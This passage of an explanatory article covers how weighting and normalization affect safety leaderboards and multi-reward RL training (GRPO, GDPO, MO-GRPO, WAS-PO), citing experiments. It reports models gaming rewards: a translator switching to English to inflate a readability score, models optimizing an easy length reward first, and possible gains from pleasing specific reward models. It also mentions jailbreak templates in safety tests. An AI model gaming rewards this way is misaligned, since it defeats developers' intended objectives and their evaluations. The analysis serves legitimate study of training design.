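The standard deviation of harmlessness scores rises from 1.1 to 11.2 points, while the sampling error rises only to 1.9. On a large leaderboard with this spread, sampling error would fall from 39% of the variance to 3%. Multiplying the old scores by 10 would have produced about the same spread but left sampling error at 39% of the variance.

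The new test changes the ranking from D, C, B, A to B, C, D, A and the variance share of harmlessness from −8% to 34%, although the weights and the models are the same. A one-point difference on the old test becomes a ten-point difference on the new one, so it now offsets ten points of helpfulness instead of one. If the evaluator chose the old trade-off deliberately, they should have lowered the weight on harmlessness when they introduced the new test. But if the old test was too easy to reveal dangerous behavior, the new trade-off may be closer to what the evaluator wanted. In either case the evaluator needs to reconsider the weights, because keeping them at 0.5 doesn't preserve the old trade-off.

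Some replacements reuse part of the old test. Artificial Analysis scores models on 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark, and calls these the hard subset. If every model had solved the other 30, dropping them would turn a raw score of 30/70 into 0 and leave a perfect score at 1, just as raising the lower anchor from 0 to 30/70 would. Each remaining problem would count 1.75 times as much. Removing questions that every model solves therefore rescales the scores without adding information about the models.

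Replacing tests also makes scores harder to compare over time. In the example, D loses 18 points between the two versions and B loses 4.5, so no single correction converts old composites into new ones. Raschka warns that scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. The gallery therefore keeps the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 on separate cards. In early November, only 15 of its 110 entries had a total under version 5.0, so readers could compare a new model with most of the older ones only if it also had a score under the earlier version.

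The Risk Index has kept the same six tests, so its scores can be compared over a longer period. The Center for AI Safety reported 33.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, the safest model at the launch in late 2025. The lowest score in the May 2026 table is 34.8, for Claude Opus 4.7. The best result therefore hardly moved in about half a year.

An evaluator can get some of both benefits by running the old and new tests side by side for a while and publishing two totals. Readers can then see whether a change in a model's standing comes from the model or from the new test. Running both tests costs more, and it becomes pointless once the old test has saturated completely.

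### Safety tests that every model passes

There is a good argument for not rescaling a saturated safety test. A ranking is meant to help people choose between models, and if every model refuses to help with bomb-making, their choice doesn't affect that risk. A raw average correctly gives the test no effect on the ranking. Rescaling the scores to restore the test's influence would let differences of a few prompts decide the order of models that are equally safe in practice.

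The argument depends on the test measuring the danger that people face. HELM Safety sends HarmBench's requests to the model directly, whereas the original benchmark, according to Stanford AIMS Lab, applies 16 attack methods to them. A model could pass the first version and fail the second. Pal's results support this, since the rate of successful attacks varied far more between models when the requests came inside jailbreak templates. If models score alike on direct requests but differ under attack, they only look equally safe, and a harder test is the right solution.

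The case for dropping a saturated test also depends on models staying safe. All six models in the November table scored at least 92 on SimpleSafetyTests, and an evaluator might reasonably have dropped it. That evaluator would have missed GLM 5.1's score of 81 in May.

Small differences near the ceiling can matter. A service that receives a million harmful requests a year would give 10,000 harmful responses with a model that is 99% harmless and 1,000 with one that is 99.9% harmless. Someone who cares about those 9,000 responses should give harmlessness a large weight, and will also need a large test to detect the difference. On 500 prompts, the two models would fail 5 and 0.5 times on average, so chance could easily hide much of the gap.

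Some evaluators may prefer to take the test out of the average and make passing it a condition of entry. The number of prompts also affects how often this gives the wrong result. If the pass mark is 98% on the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests, a model that is really 99% safe will fail about 8% of the time, and one that is really 96% safe will pass about 23% of the time. With the 995 prompts of Anthropic Red Team and the same pass mark, each mistake would happen less than 1% of the time.

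## Training experiments with several rewards

A leaderboard's comparison set changes when someone adds or removes a model. In reinforcement learning, the comparison set is often a few responses a model has written to one prompt, so it changes with every prompt. Rescaling rewards within that set therefore changes how much each reward counts relative to the others from one prompt to the next. Since 2025, researchers have tested several ways of combining rewards. Most experiments concern correctness, format and length, and only a few concern helpfulness and harmlessness.

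### Summing first or normalizing first

Many of these experiments start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, between 4 and 32 in most of the experiments below. The *advantage* of a response is how much better it scored than the others to the same prompt. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative one less likely. If there are several rewards, GRPO adds them up first and then normalizes the total, *R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ:

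advantage = (*R* − mean of *R*) / (SD of *R*)

In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed the opposite order. Their algorithm, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, turns each reward into a z-score within the group and then adds the z-scores:

advantage = *w*₁(*r*₁ − mean of *r*₁) / (SD of *r*₁) + … + *w*ₖ(*r*ₖ − mean of *r*ₖ) / (SD of *r*ₖ)

The last step rescales these sums across all the prompts in a training batch so that they don't grow as the developer adds rewards. It scales every reward by the same factor, so their relative weights don't change.

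Suppose the four invented models of the earlier sections are instead four responses to one prompt, with the same scores and weights of 0.5.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, GDPO (before the last step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 98 | −1.42 | −0.46 |
| B | 60 | 99 | −0.43 | 0.41 |
| C | 75 | 97 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| D | 80 | 96 | 1.11 | −0.09 |

GRPO trains the model to write more responses like D, the most helpful and least harmless of the four. GDPO trains it to write more responses like B and slightly fewer like D.

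The implied weights follow from how training uses the advantage. On average, an update moves the model in the direction that raises the expected value of whatever the advantage measures. The mean that the formula subtracts is the same for every response to the prompt, so it doesn't affect that direction. What remains in GDPO is *w*₁*r*₁/SD₁ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ/SDₖ, so the weight on a raw reward is

*w* / (SD of that reward on that prompt)

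Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, prove this for an idealized version of training that treats the standard deviations as constants. In the example, these weights make one point of harmlessness worth 10.7 points of helpfulness, as z-scores did for the four models. GRPO divides both rewards by the standard deviation of their total, so one point of harmlessness stays worth one point of helpfulness.

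The GDPO rate holds only for this prompt. If another prompt produced some very harmful responses, so that harmlessness had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 1.1, one point of harmlessness would be worth only 0.6 points of helpfulness. A response 3 points safer than the others on the first prompt could gain as much from its safety as one 54 points safer on the second.

The effect is smaller for pass-or-fail rewards. In a group of four responses, the standard deviation of such a reward is either 0.50 or 0.58, unless all four responses get the same result and the reward contributes nothing. In a group of 16, it ranges from 0.25 to 0.52, so the implied weight can double from one prompt to another.

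Liu and colleagues changed the order for a different reason, which is that GRPO discards information. With two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 if one response fails both and the other passes one. It gives the same advantages if the second response passes both. GDPO doubles them in that case, which seems right because the gap between the responses is larger. Another of their examples doesn't work. They write that GDPO can find differences among three responses that each pass exactly one of the two rewards. But each response then passes the second reward exactly when it fails the first, so its two z-scores are equal and opposite, and with equal weights they cancel out.

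### Tool calling and translation

Liu and colleagues first compared the algorithms on tool calling, where a model chooses a software function and fills in its inputs. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models, five times with each algorithm, and tested them on a public benchmark.

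| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without division by the SD | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

With equal weights, GRPO lets a gain of one sixth of the correctness range offset a completely wrong format. GDPO removes that difference in scale, so the improvement in formatting is expected. Accuracy also rose. Changing only the effective weights would normally improve one reward at the other's expense, so this result gives some support to the claim that GDPO learns more from the same responses.

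The 0% result is harder to explain. Some developers leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, including DeepSeek for its V3.2 model, according to Liu and colleagues. The division affects all the rewards on a prompt equally, so leaving it out doesn't change the exchange rate on any single prompt, but it does change how much each prompt counts. Without it, a prompt where correctness differs by several points produces much larger advantages than one where only the format differs, by at most one point. That may be why the model never learned the format, though Liu and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to unstable training.

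Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed the same normalization of each reward, with equal weights, in *MO-GRPO*, four months before GDPO. They prove that when rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. Auditors of published indices calculate the same correlation between a criterion and the composite, but here it determines what the model learns.

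In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, because the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English. When each reward was normalized separately, readability rose slightly to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 69% of the GRPO model's translations were not in Chinese, compared with 15% before training and 6% with separate normalization.

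Ichihara and colleagues found that adding a large penalty for writing in the wrong language worked about as well as normalizing each reward separately. With the penalty, only 1.2% of GRPO's translations were not in Chinese, compared with 0.6% with separate normalization. The readability score was inaccurate for English text under either method, but the error caused problems under GRPO because GRPO gave that score too much influence.

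Separate normalization can also leave a model almost unchanged by training. In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward for response quality, which tends to favor long answers, with a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's quality score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. With separate normalization, the scores after training were 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two conflicting rewards both matter, but a developer gains little from such training.

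They also tried measuring each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on translation data from 2021, and using those values throughout training. This also prevented the collapse into English, with slightly worse results than normalizing every group. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing each group, but warn that the statistics vary between kinds of text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to train a news summarization model in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*. They divided each reward by its standard deviation on about 5% of the training data, then gave covering the right topics twice the weight of length. This keeps the correction for scale separate from the judgment of importance, and the exchange rate between the rewards stays the same for every prompt.

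Normalizing each reward within the group is still the simplest option when the rewards have unrelated scales. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used it to combine accuracy, scored −1 or 1, with the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model produces per step. Without this normalization, training was slower and more erratic, and the total reward peaked lower.

### Rewards that are easy to earn

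Even when two rewards have the same scale, changing a weight may have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics with two pass-or-fail rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length in steps. The next table gives the percentage of responses over the limit, averaged over five mathematics tests, which was 54.2% before training. The last two columns are for a conditioned reward, which the model receives for a short response only if the answer is also correct.

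| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 10.7% | 4.9% |
| 0.75 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 17.1% | 12.3% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 1.6% | 20.2% | 13.8% |

Halving the weight of the ordinary length reward barely changed the model's behavior. Lowering it to 0.25 noticeably raised the percentage of long responses, mostly on AIME, the hardest test. The percentage there reached 4.9% with GRPO and 3.9% with GDPO.

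Liu and colleagues attribute this to one reward being easier than the other. A model can learn to write shorter answers much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems, so it maximizes the length reward first, whatever the weights. When they trained a smaller model the same way, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped at first.

GRPO's formula makes this worse on hard problems. If all 16 responses to a problem are wrong, they differ only in length. The weight on length then cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so a weight of 0.25 pushes the model toward short answers as hard as a weight of 1. Cancellation can't be the whole explanation, though, because in GDPO the weight doesn't cancel within the group, and the percentages still changed almost as little when the weight changed.

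Some of the insensitivity follows from how the two rewards trade off. A long response loses the length reward, so it increases the expected total only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the weight on length. That is impossible at a weight of 1. The chance has to rise by more than 50 percentage points at a weight of 0.5, and by more than 25 at 0.25. Probably few problems offer a gain of 50 points, in which case a model that maximized the total reward perfectly would also hardly react when the weight fell from 1 to 0.5.

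With the conditioned reward, short wrong answers no longer earn anything. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, a short response earns *p*(1 + *w*) on average and a long one earns *p*, so the long one earns more only if it multiplies the chance by more than 1 + *w*. Suppose extra work would raise the chance on a hard problem from 10% to 25%. The short answer earns more under the ordinary reward at all four weights in the table, because the gain of 0.15 is less than the smallest weight, but the long answer earns more under the conditioned reward at all four, because the chance more than doubles.

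At a weight of 1, conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and its percentage of long responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lower weights now led to more long responses at every step. GRPO also produced many more long responses with conditioning, but its average accuracy over the five tests stayed at 68.3% at a weight of 1.

A developer could likewise reward helpfulness only if the response passes a safety threshold. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a related design with scores for safety, utility and honesty. The design prioritizes safety on harmful prompts. On harmless ones, it takes a minimum, so that a very safe but useless refusal can't earn a high reward.

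### When normalization amplifies noise

Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges errors in the rewards. A reward model gives slightly different scores even to equally good responses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, point out that normalization magnifies these differences when the true differences on a prompt are small. They conclude that normalization helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered.

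Their experiments fit this. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model's scores, removing GRPO's division raised its win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative writing prompts. In mathematics, where a program checks the answer and the reward has no noise, removing the division made little difference. Removing it was disastrous in the tool-calling experiment, but the format reward there was also free of noise, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

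Li and colleagues normalized one overall reward, so they didn't test GDPO. In theory the problem is worse with GDPO, because it gives each reward the same spread even when the differences in that reward mean little. Suppose the responses to a harmless question have true standard deviations of 2 in helpfulness and 0.1 in harmlessness, and each reward model adds independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the developer adds the raw rewards with equal weights, error makes up 11% of the variance of the total. If the developer normalizes each reward first, error makes up 51%, because nearly all the variation in harmlessness is error and harmlessness now supplies half of the total variance. Most questions people ask chatbots are harmless, so this could happen often.

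### Whitening and sign reversal

Like z-scores on a leaderboard, separate normalization of rewards doesn't prevent double counting. Olaleye and colleagues proposed a correction in November 2026, and began by separating three things that a developer might mean by a weight:

- The weight applies to the raw reward. This makes it an exchange rate, and correlation needs no correction. Adding the rewards before normalizing, as GRPO does, follows this reading.
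- The weight applies to a decorrelated component of the reward. A calculation called *whitening* turns the normalized rewards into components that have no correlation with each other, while keeping each component as close as possible to its own reward.
- The weight states how strongly the total should covary with each normalized reward. This requires the inverse of the correlation matrix, as in Beauducel and Kock's formula for indices.

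Olaleye and colleagues chose the decorrelated components, reasoning that a weight of 0.3 on length shouldn't grow just because length tends to rise and fall with accuracy. They call the method Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization (WAS-PO).

The overlap they wanted to remove was large. In their tool-calling experiments, correlations between rewards accounted for 34% of the variance of an ordinary weighted sum with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four. With two rewards, the weights were 1 and 0.5 and the average correlation was 0.645, so the variance was 1² + 0.5² + 2 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.645 = 1.895, of which the last term supplies 0.645. These figures use correlations across whole batches, so they don't describe GDPO, which normalizes within each prompt. Much of the correlation came from conditioning, the remedy for easy rewards, which set the format and length rewards to zero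 whenever accuracy was zero.

Whitening can make a positive weight negative. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be two normalized rewards with correlation *ρ* and weights *a* > *b* > 0. Their weighted sum equals

(*a* + *b*)/2 × (*A*₁ + *A*₂) + (*a* − *b*)/2 × (*A*₁ − *A*₂)

Whitening divides the first term by √(1 + *ρ*) and the second by √(1 − *ρ*). If the rewards are nearly identical, *ρ* is close to 1 and the second term becomes very large. That term subtracts *A*₂, whose weight after whitening is

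(*a* + *b*) / (2√(1 + *ρ*)) − (*a* − *b*) / (2√(1 − *ρ*))

This is negative when (*a* − *b*)²(1 + *ρ*) is greater than (*a* + *b*)²(1 − *ρ*), which simplifies to

*ρ* > 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²)

With weights of 1 and 0.3, whitening makes the smaller weight negative when the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights after whitening are 2.94 and −2.01, so the method penalizes a reward that the developer wanted to encourage. Equal weights never change sign. Using the inverse correlation matrix instead would make the smaller weight negative at any correlation above the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger, which here is 0.3.

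Olaleye and colleagues observed the reversal when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics. Accuracy had a weight of 1 and the format reward had a weight of 0.3. The format reward was given only for correct answers in the required form, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. Under WAS-PO, the format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.28 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 500, while under GDPO it rose from 0.68 to 0.86. The WAS-PO model had learned to give correct answers in the wrong form because those responses had the largest advantages. It also ended with lower accuracy than the GDPO model, 0.81 against 0.86.

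The reversal lasted longer than the high correlation that caused it. By step 50 the correlation had dropped to about 0.41, below the threshold. But WAS-PO uses a running average of past correlations, which would normally have stayed above the threshold until at least step 58.

On tool calling, WAS-PO did better than GDPO in training with three or four rewards, but not on new prompts. Accuracy always had a weight of 1, and the other rewards had smaller weights. The training reward is the weighted sum of the raw rewards, averaged over the run, so its maximum rises with the number of rewards.

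| Rewards | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, WAS-PO | Accuracy on new prompts, GRPO | Accuracy on new prompts, GDPO | Accuracy on new prompts, WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

The accuracy figures for four rewards come from only two runs per method. WAS-PO also normalizes over the whole batch instead of within each prompt, and Olaleye and colleagues tested that change separately only with two rewards. The higher training reward may therefore not be due to whitening. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend WAS-PO for improving accuracy on new prompts.

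GDPO's lead over GRPO was also less consistent here than in Nvidia's experiments, and it disappeared with two and four rewards. One possible reason is that accuracy and format both ran from 0 to 1, so there was no sixfold difference in range to affect GRPO.

Olaleye and colleagues ran no experiments with safety rewards, but they warn that whitening could train a model to be less safe if the safety reward has the smaller weight and correlates strongly with another reward. Developers can use the formula to check for this in advance. In HelpSteer2, for example, the goodness weights on helpfulness and correctness are 0.65 and 0.8, so the threshold is 0.98. People's ratings of the two correlate at 0.943, so whitening those two alone wouldn't reverse either. If the weights were 1 and 0.5, the threshold would be 0.8, and whitening would reverse the reward with the smaller weight. Helpfulness and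 harmlessness often correlate negatively, and negative correlations never cause a reversal.

*CorrGRPO* (2026), which also uses correlations to normalize rewards, notes that such methods can't correct a badly chosen reward and that the resulting behavior still depends on the weights.

### Runs with helpfulness and harmlessness rewards

Some developers use GDPO for safety work. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes training a model to judge whether AI agents have behaved safely. The model receives separate rewards for identifying how the agent failed, what harm could result and where the risk came from, weighted 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. All three rewards are pass or fail, so normalization distorts these weights less than it would with continuous scores.

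In *GD2PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba directly compared GRPO, GDPO and their own extension of GDPO, which filters out some responses. They trained two models on general instructions, with one reward model scoring helpfulness and another scoring harmlessness. The next table averages their results over three sets of test prompts.

| Model | Method | Usefulness | Harmlessness | Average |
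|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | GRPO | 5.17 | 6.34 | 5.76 |
| | GDPO | 5.22 | 6.30 | 5.76 |
| | GDPO with filtering | 5.27 | 6.35 | 5.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GRPO | 4.87 | 5.98 | 5.42 |
| | GDPO | 5.06 | 6.14 | 5.60 |
| | GDPO with filtering | 5.16 | 6.24 | 5.70 |

Switching from GRPO to GDPO made Llama slightly more useful and slightly less harmless, which left its average score unchanged. It improved Qwen on both measures. Two models are too few to tell which result is typical. The same reward models scored responses in training and in testing, so part of any gain may come from learning to produce responses that those particular reward models score highly. People or a separate judge might not have noticed an improvement.

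The team also measured how often the two rewards disagreed, with a response above average on one and below average on the other. The disagreement persisted throughout training, whereas on tool calling it often faded after the early steps. GDPO adds the two advantages, so they partly cancel when the rewards disagree. The stricter version of the filter, used in the table, trains only on responses that are above average on both rewards or below average on both. It also makes smaller updates on prompts where few responses remain.

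The filter makes the weights much less important, because the rewards agree on whether each remaining response is above or below average. But it also discards the cases that require a trade-off. All four responses in the table at the start of this section are above average on one criterion and below average on the other, so the filter would drop them all. The model would learn nothing from that prompt about whether 3 points of harmlessness are worth 20 points of helpfulness.
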